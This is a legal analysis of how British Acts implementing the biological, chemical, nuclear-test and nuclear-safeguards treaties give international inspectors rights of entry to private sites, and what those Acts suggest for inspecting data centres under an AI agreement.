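# British Acts for chemical, biological and nuclear treaties as models for AI inspection powers

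## Why international inspectors need an Act of Parliament

Some arms control treaties let an international body send inspectors into factories, laboratories and power stations to check that a state is complying. When the United Kingdom ratifies such a treaty (formally commits itself to it), the government takes on a duty towards other states, but the treaty does not bind the owner of a British factory. An inspector can enter that factory without the owner's consent only if an Act of Parliament gives them the right. An Act that gives a treaty obligation effect in domestic law is called an implementing Act. Six Acts passed between 1974 and 2018 implement treaties on biological weapons, chemical weapons, nuclear tests and civil nuclear material. Some of them give international inspectors wide rights of entry, while others give none.

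Artificial intelligence raises the same question because many proposals for an international agreement on advanced AI depend on inspectors checking what happens inside data centres, which house the chips that developers use to train and run their models. Private companies own most data centres, so Britain's signature on such an agreement would not by itself give inspectors the right to enter them.

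### Treaties and trespass

The United Kingdom follows dualism, the rule that a treaty binds the state internationally but does not change anyone's rights at home until Parliament legislates. Ministers make treaties under the royal prerogative, the remainder of the Crown's old powers, which they can use without first asking Parliament. Since the seventeenth century, the prerogative has not included a power to change domestic law. In *Miller* (2017), the UK Supreme Court said that dualism "exists to protect Parliament not ministers". It explained that ministers may make treaties on their own authority only because treaties do not change domestic law. If they did, a minister could legislate by signing one.

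In *Miller*, the government wanted to use the prerogative to give notice of withdrawal from the European Union. The judges held by eight to three that the government needed an Act first, because withdrawal would take away rights that people held in domestic law (Fairclough, 2017, *New Judgment*).

Lawyers usually cite an older case for dualism, *Maclaine Watson & Company Limited v. Department of Trade and Industry* (1989, reported 1990). States had set up the International Tin Council by treaty, and when it went bankrupt, as Oxford University Press's *Chapter 4 Interactive key cases* recounts, its creditors sued in the British courts. In the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, Lord Oliver held that a treaty which Parliament has not enacted can neither give individuals rights nor take away rights they already have. The creditors cared about the first point, but the second matters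 more for inspections, because an occupier's right to refuse entry is one of the rights a treaty cannot remove.

That right comes from the law of trespass. In *Entick v Carrington* (1765), the King's messengers had seized the private papers of the writer John Entick under a warrant from a Secretary of State. Entick sued them for trespass and won, because neither statute nor precedent allowed the minister to issue such a warrant. The editor's note in Howell's *State Trials* gives the chief point decided as the illegality of a warrant to seize papers in a case of seditious libel. The judgment is famous for a broader principle, that an official who enters private property must be able to point to a law that permits it. There is some doubt about the famous wording, because Lincoln's Inn, the London barristers' society, which holds a manuscript report of the case, points out that the best-known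 lines of Lord Camden's judgment come from a version printed in 1781 and are missing from two manuscripts closer to the event.

The doubt is more about the judge's remarks than his decision, and later courts have continued to apply the rule. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *A common law principle* collects several Australian examples. In one, *Halliday v Nevill*, Justice Brennan treated officials and private persons alike, so a police officer who enters without the permission of the person in possession commits a trespass unless some law authorises the entry. An inspector from The Hague or Vienna who enters without permission or a statute authorising it also commits a trespass.

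An inspection regime cannot rely on occupiers' consent. No Act is needed when a company invites an inspector in, but the occupier with the most to hide is also the most likely to refuse. If one did, the United Kingdom would be in breach of its treaty and have no lawful way to put things right.

Ministers probably could not authorise the entry under the prerogative instead. The Supreme Court described two situations in which an exercise of the prerogative does affect private persons. Some prerogative powers are themselves powers to interfere with people or their property, such as the Crown's power to destroy property in wartime for the defence of the country. Others change the facts to which an existing law applies. For example, when the Crown extended British territorial waters, broadcasting from ships in the added strip became a crime, though the law on broadcasting had not changed. Sending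 a foreign official round a private plant in peacetime does not seem to fit either situation, and *Entick* is close to direct authority against it.

Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, the government must lay a treaty before both Houses for 21 sitting days before ratifying it, as UK Parliament's *Treaty* explains. The Lords can object but cannot stop ratification. If the Commons objects, the government must lay a statement of its reasons, and a further 21-day period begins. The procedure does not require a vote in favour. The Centre for Inclusive Trade Policy notes that people often defend this by appealing to dualism, since a treaty that needs domestic effect has to come back to Parliament as a bill anyway. Under government guidance published in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's evidence (2024), any necessary legislation should be in place before ratification. For an inspection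 treaty, the bill should therefore come before ratification, and Parliament has much more say over the bill than over the treaty.

### What the four treaties require

The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972, bans states from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or retaining biological agents and toxins that have no peaceful justification, along with the weapons and equipment for delivering them. It did not set up an inspectorate. Parliament put the ban into British law through the *Biological Weapons Act 1974*.

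The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and has a permanent body to check compliance, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The OPCW's ordinary work begins with the declaration, a state's formal report on relevant sites, materials and activities. The state compiles it from information that firms must supply. In Britain, a small national authority inside a government department does this work. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *The UK Chemical Weapons Convention National Authority* describes how the authority collects information on certain toxic chemicals from companies, universities and others and passes it to the OPCW. The authority also arranges regular OPCW visits to chemical plants and defence sites around the country.

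Most of the discussion of inspection below uses two terms from this Convention. A routine inspection checks a declared site against its declaration. It requires no accusation and, like a hygiene inspection of a restaurant, does not imply that the firm is under suspicion. A challenge inspection is one that a treaty party requests because it suspects another party of a breach. It is needed because it can reach undeclared sites, and a state that was cheating would be unlikely to declare the site involved.

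Parliament implemented the Convention with the *Chemical Weapons Act 1996*. The Act defines both kinds of inspection by reference to numbered parts of the Convention's annex on verification, so a reader needs the treaty text to follow the definitions. It also covers a less common kind, the assistance inspection, for when a state asks for help because someone has used or threatened to use chemical weapons against it. An observer, normally from the state that requested the inspection, may accompany the team on a challenge inspection.

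Officials of the inspected state escort international inspectors around a site, both to watch them and to help them. British statutes have used several names for these officials. The *Arms Control and Disarmament (Inspections) Act 1991*, which covers a treaty on conventional forces, provides for an "escort team" that accompanies inspectors at all times. The 1996 Act has an "in-country escort", and the 1998 Act on nuclear tests has a "UK representative", who accompanies the inspectors and liaises with them. Under the 1996 Act, the escort's members can call on a police constable if someone is getting in the way, and the occupier can ask the members to produce the document that authorises the visit.

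The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has a narrower purpose. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, each party undertakes not to carry out any nuclear explosion, to prevent one anywhere under its control, and not to encourage or take part in one elsewhere. Most of the checking is done remotely. Foreign Office notes from April 1998, reproduced in Disarmament Diplomacy's *UK & France CTBT Ratifications* (1998), describe a planned network of 321 monitoring stations that would detect any explosion above one kiloton, and a data centre to analyse their data. Inspectors visit only when somebody suspects a test, so an on-site inspection under this treaty is much closer to a challenge inspection than to a routine one.

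The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force. It needs ratification by 44 named states, some of which still have not ratified it. Six had done so by April 1998, and the Foreign Office thought then that the treaty was unlikely to enter into force soon. Parliament nevertheless passed the *Nuclear Explosions (Prohibition and Inspections) Act 1998* to prepare for the treaty's entry into force.

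Civil nuclear material comes under a different arrangement. Checks called safeguards confirm that material in the civil nuclear industry stays there. They cannot aim to show that the United Kingdom has no nuclear weapons, because the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons recognises it as a nuclear-weapon state. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the checks under an agreement made with the United Kingdom on 7 June 2018, which replaced one from 1976. Its inspectors visit nuclear facilities, check them against the records and verify the design of the plant. The *Nuclear Safeguards and Electricity (Finance) Act 1978* gives them the right to do so.

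Inspectors who check only the material a state has declared can miss material it has not declared. The Additional Protocol, a further agreement of the same date in 2018, gives the IAEA more information and wider access, beyond declared nuclear material. It covers more kinds of location and allows inspectors to take environmental samples over a wide area to look for traces of nuclear material. The *Nuclear Safeguards Act 2000* gives the protocol effect in UK law. Parliament passed the Act for an earlier protocol of 1998, and ministers have since updated it to refer to the new one.

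### The six Acts and their status

The remaining statute is the *Nuclear Safeguards Act 2018*, which Parliament passed as the UK prepared to leave Euratom, the European nuclear body. The table compares it with the other five. In the fourth column, an "authorisation" is a document in which the Secretary of State gives one named inspection team the legal right to enter one described area. A "standing right" is a right to enter without such a document for each visit.

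| Act | Treaty | Main function | Source of international inspectors' right of entry | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Act 1974 | Biological Weapons Convention | Makes biological weapons a crime | None | Yes |
| Nuclear Safeguards and Electricity (Finance) Act 1978 | Safeguards agreement with the IAEA | Lets the IAEA inspect nuclear facilities | Section 2: standing right for designated IAEA inspectors | Yes |
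| Chemical Weapons Act 1996 | Chemical Weapons Convention | Bans chemical weapons; provides for licences, declarations and inspections | Section 25: authorisation for each inspection | Yes |
| Nuclear Explosions (Prohibition and Inspections) Act 1998 | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Bans nuclear explosions; provides for inspections | Section 5: authorisation for each inspection, once in force | No, never commenced |
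| Nuclear Safeguards Act 2000 | Additional Protocol with the IAEA | Collects the information the IAEA needs; gives it wider access | Section 5: standing right for designated IAEA inspectors | Yes |
| Nuclear Safeguards Act 2018 | Safeguards agreements that ministers specify | Sets up the domestic safeguards regime | None of its own | Yes, several provisions only since 31 December 2020 |

The 2018 Act concerns the domestic regime. It lets ministers make safeguards regulations for the civil nuclear industry, which the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's own nuclear regulator, enforces. British sites have to admit IAEA inspectors because of the Acts of 1978 and 2000. The 2018 Act is the easiest of the six to misread, because it is the most recent and its title sounds the most relevant. Section 2 of the 2018 Act let ministers amend the earlier Acts to fit a new agreement with the IAEA,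 but Parliament limited that power to five years.

The 1998 Act poses a different difficulty because its text looks like working law, although neither its inspection provisions nor its opening offence of causing a nuclear explosion has ever been brought into force. Section 15 leaves the starting date to an order by the Secretary of State. The government's legislation website marks the Act from section 1 onwards, including the commencement section, as "Prospective", which means not yet in force.

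This did not stop the United Kingdom from ratifying. The Act received royal assent on 18 March 1998, and ratification followed on 6 April. According to the Foreign Office's notes in Disarmament Diplomacy, the Act enabled the country to ratify. Having legislation "in place" evidently meant having it on the statute book, so that a minister could bring it into force once the treaty was in force and there were inspectors to admit. That may be a useful precedent for an AI agreement, which could also spend years waiting for reluctant states. It is weaker evidence about how an inspection would go, because no inspector has ever entered a British site under the 1998 Act and no occupier has had occasion to object.

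The Biological Weapons Act 1974 has been in force for half a century and makes no provision for international inspectors. It gives a power of entry only to a constable with a search warrant, who may bring anyone the warrant names. A magistrate can grant the warrant only on reasonable suspicion of an offence.

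## A ban without inspectors: the Biological Weapons Act 1974

The UK Parliament implemented the Biological Weapons Convention in an Act of seven short sections. Section 1 of the 1974 Act makes it a crime for individuals and companies to do what the Convention forbids states to do, from developing biological weapons to retaining them. The ban covers biological agents and toxins of a type and in a quantity that have "no justification" for a peaceful purpose, such as preventing disease. It also covers weapons and other equipment designed to use agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in armed conflict. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

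The Act's wording closely follows Article I of the Convention and, like Article I, does not expressly ban the use of biological weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned their use in war. The omission matters little in practice, because anyone who uses a biological weapon must first have made or acquired it. If a company commits the offence through the negligence of a director or manager, that person is also guilty and faces the same maximum sentence. Prosecutors in England and Wales need the consent of the Attorney General, the government's chief law officer, to bring a case.

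The original offence had two gaps. It did not cover a supplier who sold lawfully held stock to a weapon-maker, or a broker who arranged the sale without holding the material. It also did not cover a British scientist who worked on a weapon abroad. Parliament closed both gaps in December 2001 with the *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001*. It is now an offence to transfer an agent or toxin, or to arrange a transfer, if someone is likely to keep or use it for a non-peaceful purpose and the person making the transfer knows this or has reason to believe it. Section 1 also now applies to acts abroad by British nationals, Scottish partnerships and companies incorporated in the United Kingdom. A further amendment let the customs authorities prosecute cases that involve production overseas or movement across a border.

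Enforcement depends on police search warrants under section 4, which can also cover an offence somebody is about to commit. A warrant lets a constable force entry, search the premises and the people in them, copy or seize documents, and take samples of any substance. The wording does not prevent a magistrate from naming a foreign microbiologist as one of the constable's companions. But the microbiologist would be there to help search for evidence of a crime and could not choose the building. The Act also makes no provision for reporting the results to another government. If the Canadian government had doubts about a British laboratory, it would have to persuade the British police, who would then have to persuade a British magistrate.

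### Purposes and lists

Arms control lawyers call the test in section 1 a general purpose criterion. It bans an item according to its intended use, type and quantity, whether or not the item is on a list. A ban on biological weapons needs this kind of test because a weapon may contain the same organism that a vaccine manufacturer grows.

The criterion also works well for new inventions. The 1974 Act covers "any microbial or other biological agent" and any toxin, whatever its origin or method of production. *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by Richard Guthrie of CBW Events, records that in August 2026 the chair of the treaty talks in Geneva drew attention to recent reports that people had used artificial intelligence to design viruses not previously seen in nature. The 1974 Act would apply to such a virus from the day somebody made it, whereas a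 list would not cover it until an official had heard of it and added it.

The Chemical Weapons Act 1996 applies the same idea through a very wide definition and an exemption. It defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that, through its action on life processes, can cause death, permanent harm or temporary incapacity to people or animals. That includes chlorine, which waterworks use every day. Section 2 then exempts any object that the person intends only for permitted purposes. These are peaceful purposes, protection against toxic chemicals, law enforcement, and military purposes that do not depend on poisoning as a method of warfare. In deciding what the person intended, a court must consider the types and quantities of the objects.

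The 1974 Act requires the type and quantity themselves to have a peaceful justification, and section 1(1)(a) does not mention anyone's intention. The 1996 Act instead treats type and quantity as evidence of what the person intended.

The 1996 Act also has a list, copied from Schedule 1 to the Convention's annex on chemicals. Nobody may use, produce or possess a chemical on that list, even for a permitted purpose, without a licence from the Secretary of State.

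Ricin, a poison found in castor beans, is a good test case because all of these rules cover it. It is a toxin under the 1974 Act and a toxic chemical under the 1996 Act, and it is also on the list. Suppose a laboratory developing a ricin vaccine holds far more ricin than its research could ever use, only because it manages its stock carelessly.

Read literally, the 1974 Act makes the laboratory guilty of an offence, because the quantity of ricin has no peaceful justification. A court might still require proof of a guilty mind, as English courts usually do for serious crimes, but it would have to read that requirement into the section. Under section 2 of the 1996 Act, the director is innocent if the jury accepts that the ricin was only ever for vaccine research, though the size of the stock will make the jury harder to persuade. Under the list, the director's motives are irrelevant, and the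 only question is whether the laboratory has a licence that covers the stock.

A director might hold a stock of the right size for vaccine research but secretly intend to use it as a weapon. The 1996 Act fits this case well, provided that the prosecution can prove the intention. The 1974 Act is harder to apply, because the type and quantity are what an honest laboratory would have. A prosecutor would probably argue that the justification must be this laboratory's own, and that a sham vaccine project provides none. That reading is reasonable, though the section does not state it explicitly. The list is little help here, because a licensed laboratory that stays within its terms looks the same whatever its director is planning.

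The anthrax bacterium is harder still. It is a living organism, not a chemical, so only the 1974 Act's test applies. A vaccine plant may have good reason to grow it in large volumes, so a large stock there is not very alarming. A small stock on the day of a search is not very reassuring either, because a technician can grow a vial of bacteria into a large batch within days. An investigator would probably learn more from the equipment than from the quantity. A machine for milling dried bacteria into a powder fine enough to inhale would be difficult to explain at a plant that makes an injected vaccine.

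A list is much easier to inspect against than a purpose test. A chemist can test a sample and report whether a listed substance is present, whereas judging purpose requires knowledge of the business, its records and sometimes its owner's intentions. But a list leaves out whatever its drafters did not think of. The 1996 Act addresses this by using a purpose test for the most serious crime and a list for day-to-day control. In 1974 Parliament enacted only the purpose test.

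### Why the Convention has no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has no equivalent of the OPCW. Its permanent staff is an Implementation Support Unit, which began with three people in 2006 and gained a fourth, temporary post for 2023 to 2027. The unit runs databases and helps states complete the reports on relevant activities that they exchange as confidence-building measures, but it does not carry out inspections.

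States did try to add inspections. A special conference in 1994 set up an Ad Hoc Group to strengthen the Convention, and the group went on to negotiate a protocol, a legally binding addition that would have provided for declarations and visits. A British diplomat, Sir Michael Weston, led consultations on measures to promote compliance, according to a 1997 report by the group. The negotiations collapsed in 2001, after the United States rejected the draft that July.

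American officials argued that the protocol would catch few cheats. A weapons programme can use the same fermenters as a legitimate company, in quite a small building, and its staff can clean up before visitors arrive. The officials also feared that visits would expose their country's biodefence work and companies' trade secrets, and the drug industry shared the worry about trade secrets. A company's production strain may be among its most valuable assets, and an inspector's sample might contain it.

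Supporters of the protocol replied that inspections can be useful without catching every cheat. A government with a hidden programme would have to keep its declarations, purchase records, equipment and staff consistent with a cover story, and could never be sure that a visit would not expose it. On trade secrets, supporters noted that the chemical industry already admitted OPCW inspectors under managed access, meaning agreed limits on what inspectors see.

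The answer on trade secrets seems fairly good, since chemical companies had similar fears and inspections under the chemical treaty went ahead anyway. The objection about detection is harder to dismiss, because an inspector at a chemical plant can compare the tonnes that went in with the tonnes that came out, but can't do the same with bacteria that double in number every hour or so. Even so, this shows only that biological inspections would be weaker than chemical ones, not that having none is better. A quarter of a century later, there are still no inspections under the biological treaty.

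Talks on verification resumed after a review conference in 2022 created a working group to strengthen the Convention. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) shows how much influence the old objections still have. Under the October 2025 text, verification measures should not prejudice national security or intellectual property, and investigations of suspected breaches should balance effective checking with protecting confidential information. The draft also encourages states to run practice inspections with industry, which is a sensible way to find out how serious the trade secrets problem is.

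The draft recommends that states set up another working group, on compliance and verification, but does not propose an inspectorate. The group would consider on-site checks, mandatory declarations, ways of investigating alleged breaches and options for a permanent organisation. It would report to the review conference due in 2032, unless states called a special conference sooner. So even if the present talks succeed, Parliament is unlikely to need a bill to admit biological weapons inspectors before the 2030s.

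Success is not assured. In February 2026, CBW Events reported a "clear consensus" that the next review conference, in 2027, should create the new group. But at the August session, the United States questioned the references to legally binding measures. The Netherlands led small-group talks on verification and produced a compromise that drew on Article I of the Convention. By the end of the week, delegations had agreed on almost all the disputed sub-paragraphs about what the new group would discuss (Guthrie, *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections*, CBW Events, 2026).

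By then delegations had agreed, formally or informally, to 93.5 per cent of the draft. That agreement is provisional, because the group works by consensus and no state has to stand by its agreement to one paragraph if the report as a whole fails. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, the chair told delegates that the difficulty lay in the last steps, as in climbing the Himalaya. Most delegations broadly support the draft, but Iran and Russia have objected in recent sessions. Some of the worst disagreements are not about inspections. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) highlights the dispute over transfer controls, in which some states want easier access to biological materials and technology while others insist on their right to refuse exports.

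The group has one week left, from 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

### Police checks on laboratories

Parliament introduced its own checks without waiting for a treaty. Part 7 of the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, passed months after the protocol talks collapsed, controls the security of dangerous pathogens and toxins in British laboratories. Unlike the 1974 Act, it works from a list. The occupier of a laboratory must notify the Secretary of State before keeping or using a listed substance there. The police can then demand information about the laboratory's security and the people with access to the substance. After giving notice, they can enter to assess the security measures, and they can direct the occupier to improve them.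 The Secretary of State has stronger powers, and can order the occupier to dispose of a substance or deny a particular person access to it.

These powers go well beyond a search warrant under the 1974 Act, because the police can visit a laboratory that is not under suspicion. An officer can find out whether a listed pathogen is on the premises, whether the freezer is locked and who has the key. But the visits are meant to stop terrorists from stealing pathogens, and a laboratory could have excellent security and still hold far more of an agent than any peaceful project needs.

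Another country could not rely much on the results in any case, because the officers work for the government whose compliance is in question, and Part 7 does not give a treaty partner any right to accompany them or read what they find. If the partner suspects the British state itself of running a weapons programme, a clean report from the British police is only that state's own assurance. The Soviet Union, for example, joined the Convention and then ran an enormous biological weapons programme, partly behind a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, and no domestic inspector would have reported it. Part 7 would still be useful if states ever agreed a protocol, because the government already has a register of many of the laboratories it would need to declare.

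### An AI agreement without verification

If states signed an AI agreement without verification provisions, Parliament would be in much the same position as in 1974. It could create a crime and let the police investigate with a warrant, but there would be no international inspectors to admit. A purpose test would also make the crime hard to prove. With ricin, the type and quantity give a court some evidence of the owner's purpose. A general-purpose AI model offers much less, since the same model can help one user design a vaccine and another attack a hospital's computers, and its developer may intend neither. An inspector also can't simply check what the model is capable of. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that people often discover an AI system's capabilities only after training or even releasing it, which is why governments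 have used compute, the amount of processing that goes into training, as a stand-in.

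## The right of international inspectors to enter private sites

Where a treaty provides for inspections, Parliament has given inspectors access in two ways. The 1996 Act on chemical weapons and the 1998 Act on nuclear tests rely on an authorisation for each inspection, while the 1978 and 2000 Acts on nuclear safeguards give IAEA inspectors a standing right of entry.

The authorisation goes back to the Arms Control and Disarmament (Inspections) Act 1991, which the UK Parliament passed for a treaty limiting tanks, artillery and other conventional forces in Europe. Most of what those inspectors wanted to see was on military bases, which the government could open without an Act. But the treaty also allowed challenge inspections within an area of up to 65 square kilometres, which might include a private farm or warehouse. The Act's powers of entry therefore cover only challenge inspections, and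 apply to Crown land only where a private person has a right to occupy it.

Under the 1991 Act, the minister can issue an authorisation only once the government has granted another state's request to inspect. Parliament left that condition out of the 1996 Act because a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention has no right to refuse a challenge inspection. In most other respects, the Acts of 1996 and 1998 follow the 1991 Act closely, in places word for word.

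### What an authorisation contains

A chemical inspection begins when the OPCW notifies the British government of the site, the type of inspection and the names of the inspectors. The Secretary of State may then issue an authorisation under section 25 of the 1996 Act. The authorisation must describe the area of the inspection, state its type, and name every member of the team, the official in charge of the escort and, for a challenge inspection, any observer.

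The authorisation gives inspectors no right of entry outside what the Act calls the specified area, a limit that matters most to neighbouring occupiers. To enter a suspicious shed across the road, for example, inspectors need the owner's consent or an amendment from the minister. The minister can vary the area as often as necessary, and each change takes effect at the time stated in the amendment. This is important in a challenge inspection, where the team may reach the site before the two sides have agreed on its boundary.

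The Act lets the minister amend only the area specified in an authorisation, not the names of the inspectors. If an inspector falls ill and the OPCW sends a substitute, the minister apparently has to issue a new authorisation.

An inspection authorised as routine follows the treaty's rules for declared sites, while one authorised as a challenge inspection follows a separate part of the treaty with its own timetable. So a team that finds something alarming during a routine inspection can't use challenge powers unless another state requests a challenge inspection and the minister authorises it.

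An observer has rights of access and entry but, unlike the inspection team, no right of inspection. Under the Convention, the observer can phone their embassy and make recommendations, which the team can ignore.

The authorisation also gives the escort a right of entry and lets police officers help. If a plant manager locks the gate, a member of the escort must show them a copy of the authorisation. If the gate stays locked, the escort can ask a constable for help, and the constable may use whatever reasonable force they consider necessary for the inspection to go ahead. The inspectors have no power to use force. The manager cannot go to court to stop the inspection while it is under way.

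Section 5 of the 1998 Act, which covers test-ban inspections, is very similar to the 1996 Act's provision. The authorisation need not state the type of inspection, because the test-ban treaty has only one. It must name every UK representative, whereas the 1996 Act requires only the name of the person in charge of the escort.

### Access rights borrowed from the treaty

Both Acts rely on the treaties to define what inspectors may do inside a site, rather than listing the powers themselves. Lawyers call this incorporation by reference. The 1996 Act gives inspectors "such rights of access, entry and unobstructed inspection" as they have under the Convention's verification annex, and the 1998 Act does the same with the inspection provisions of the test-ban treaty.

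A chemical company therefore has to look in the annex to learn what it must allow. *General Rules of Verification*, as published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, gives inspectors unimpeded access to the site and the right to choose which items to inspect. They can read any records they consider relevant, and can interview staff as long as government representatives are present. The government can object to a question as irrelevant, but if the team leader insists on it, the team puts the question in writing.

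Inspectors can also ask for photographs. Under the rules in Acts Online's *Inspection team and inspected State Party rights*, representatives of the government or the site take the pictures, and each side keeps a copy. If the team still can't explain something by the end of the visit, it must include the question in its report. Inspectors may not operate any of the plant's equipment, so they must ask the site to run any machine they need to see working.

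The main advantage of incorporation by reference is that inspectors' rights in Britain match those the government agreed to in the treaty. If the drafters had written their own list and left out interviews, for example, a company could have refused to allow interviews and put the United Kingdom in breach. The disadvantage is that an occupier who has only the Act cannot tell what inspectors may do. The 1991 Act partly solved this by printing the relevant treaty provisions in a schedule "for ease of reference". That was easier with a few pages of protocol than it would have been with the chemical treaty's long annex.

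A treaty places duties on states, not companies. The annex obliges the inspected state to supply information but mentions no duty on the plant manager. The Act fills this gap by making it an offence to refuse a request from the escort or a constable without a reasonable excuse, if the request is meant to help the inspection proceed as the annex requires. So when an inspector wants a batch record and the manager is unwilling, the escort should make the request, because refusing the inspector is an offence only if it amounts to wilful obstruction.

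The Acts deal with treaty amendments in different ways. Under section 13 of the 1998 Act, the Secretary of State can modify the Act by order to reflect an amendment to the test-ban treaty. Both Houses must normally approve the order first, though a simpler procedure applies to some amendments. The Nuclear Safeguards Act 2000 refers to the Additional Protocol as signed on 7 June 2018, and only changes to two annexes take effect in the Act automatically.

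The 2000 Act also contains a useful safeguard against vague treaty language. The Additional Protocol lists inspection methods, such as taking samples, and then adds "other objective measures". Under the Act, a measure counts only if the Secretary of State has specified it in an order, so inspectors cannot decide for themselves what the phrase covers. An AI agreement might need a similar arrangement, since the methods for checking a computer system are likely to change faster than Parliament can pass Acts. Ministers could add a new method by order, and companies would know about it before the inspectors arrived.

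### The minister's discretion

Under section 25, the Secretary of State "may" issue an authorisation, so the Act does not oblige the minister to let anyone in.

Many inspections do not strictly need an authorisation, because the company agrees to the visit or the site belongs to the government, so a duty to issue one every time would create some pointless paperwork.

But the same word would let a minister block an inspection by not signing the authorisation. The United Kingdom would then breach the Convention, and the OPCW could complain through diplomatic channels. It could not enforce the Convention in a British court, for the same reason that the creditors of the International Tin Council lost their case.

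Someone could seek judicial review, in which a court examines whether a minister has used a power lawfully. The House of Lords held in *Padfield v Minister of Agriculture* (1968) that a minister must use a discretionary power to promote the purposes of the Act that created it, and the purpose of section 25 is clearly to let inspectors in. The argument is reasonable, but I doubt it would help much in practice, because judges are reluctant to overrule ministers on national security and the case might well outlast the inspection.

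The nuclear safeguards Acts avoid this problem, because a minister who does nothing cannot keep the inspectors out.

### The standing right of nuclear inspectors

IAEA inspectors get their basic right of entry from section 2 of the Nuclear Safeguards and Electricity (Finance) Act 1978. Anyone the IAEA has designated as an inspector under the safeguards agreement may enter "any facility or part thereof", inspect it and do anything else they reasonably need to for the inspection. They may also enter to check that the facility matches the design information the IAEA holds.

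The right is broad, but it applies only in the cases the safeguards agreement specifies. Where the agreement requires advance notice, an inspector who arrives without it has no right to enter. "Facility" has the technical meaning given in the agreement, so section 2 would not give an inspector the right to enter an ordinary office block.

Section 5 of the 2000 Act gives inspectors access to the wider range of places covered by the Additional Protocol, including those the IAEA chooses for environmental sampling. Any agreed managed access arrangements limit what they can do there. An officer authorised by the ONR, the British nuclear regulator, may accompany them.

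IAEA inspectors have more authority of their own than OPCW inspectors. Under the 2000 Act, an inspector can ask a constable for help without going through an escort. It is an offence to refuse an inspector's reasonable request without a reasonable excuse, and under the 1978 Act an inspector can require the operator to carry out an operation in the plant. But there is no authorisation that an occupier can ask to see. A certificate from the ONR settles any dispute in court about an inspector's status, but neither section entitles the occupier to see one at the gate.

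The type of site only partly explains why the 1996 Act uses an authorisation for each inspection while the 2000 Act gives inspectors a standing right of entry. Nuclear facilities are few, and the IAEA visits some of them regularly, so a fresh authorisation each time would be a nuisance. A chemical challenge inspection could take place at almost any building in the country, which is a good reason to make a minister describe the area first. But the 1996 Act also uses authorisations for routine visits to declared plants, and the standing right in the 2000 Act extends well beyond nuclear facilities. Parliament may have kept to the method it had already used for each organisation.

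### Instruments and immunities

Some checks need to continue after the inspectors leave, so an authorisation under the 1996 Act lets the team maintain, replace or adjust instruments and other objects at the site, where the annex allows it. Interfering with a container, instrument or other object that the team has installed is an offence unless there is a reasonable excuse, such as moving a sensor to put out a fire. This protection lasts for as long as the object stays there under the annex, which may be long after the inspection ends. The 2000 Act similarly protects anything that IAEA inspectors place on land. The 1998 Act has no equivalent offence.

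These provisions may matter more for AI than they have for chemicals. An inspector who spends a day in a data centre can learn little about what its chips do for the rest of the year, so an agreement might well depend on monitoring devices left in the building.

OPCW inspectors also have most of the immunities of a diplomat while they are in the country for an inspection. Section 27 of the 1996 Act provides these by applying parts of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations. The police cannot arrest an inspector or search their papers, and the courts cannot try them for a crime or hear most civil claims against them. Nobody may seize the team's samples and approved equipment, and customs officers cannot charge duty on them. Observers have the personal immunities too.

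The immunities protect inspectors from a government that might invent a criminal charge to get hold of their notes. They may also leave a company with no remedy in the British courts against an inspector who steals a formula. The OPCW's Director-General can waive an inspector's immunity from legal proceedings if the immunity would obstruct justice and waiving it would not harm the Convention. Under section 27, the waiver takes effect in Britain only when the inspector is handed a notice from the Secretary of State.

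Under the treaty's annex, inspectors keep their immunity for official acts after they leave the country, but section 27 of the Act protects them only while they are in the United Kingdom for an inspection or in transit to or from one. On its own, section 27 would not protect a former inspector who returned on holiday and faced a claim about an earlier visit, although other legislation on international organisations might. The 1991 Act expressly covered this situation. The Acts of 1978 and 2000 contain no immunity clauses for IAEA inspectors, whose immunities come from separate legislation.

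### How quickly inspectors can get in

Routine chemical inspections have fairly relaxed timetables. According to the UK National Authority's guide for industry, *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a plant that handles chemicals on the Convention's second list gets at least 48 hours' notice. A plant that makes chemicals on the third list, or large amounts of ordinary organic chemicals, gets at least 120 hours. The inspection can last up to 96 hours at the first kind of plant and up to 24 hours at the others, with up to another 24 hours for writing the report.

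A challenge inspection moves faster at the start. The requesting state must specify the site, and the inspected state may get only 12 hours' notice before the team lands. Part X of the annex, as given in *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets the following deadlines for an undeclared site, in hours from the team's arrival at the point of entry, which in Britain is an airport.

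| Deadline | What must happen |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before arrival | The OPCW tells the inspected state where the site is |
| 12 hours after arrival | The state starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 hours | The state accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another |
| 36 hours | The team reaches the perimeter |
| 108 hours | The team gets access inside the perimeter |

The 108 hours allow time for a dispute over the perimeter. If the state proposes a different perimeter, the two sides can negotiate for up to 72 hours after the team reaches the site. If they still disagree, the state's version becomes final, but the state must still provide access inside the requested perimeter. The inspection can then last up to 84 hours, or longer if the state agrees. At many declared sites the team gets in much sooner, because it must reach the perimeter within 24 hours and the briefing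 before access can take no more than three hours.

An undeclared site could therefore have 120 hours between the first notice and the inspectors' entry. In the meantime, the inspectors can photograph traffic at the exits and take air and soil samples near the perimeter. They can also inspect vehicles leaving the site, subject to managed access, but not people or their private cars. This delay is tolerable if the evidence is a contaminated reactor vessel, but it would be a serious weakness in an AI inspection, because an employee could carry out important files on a drive in a pocket or delete them without leaving the building.

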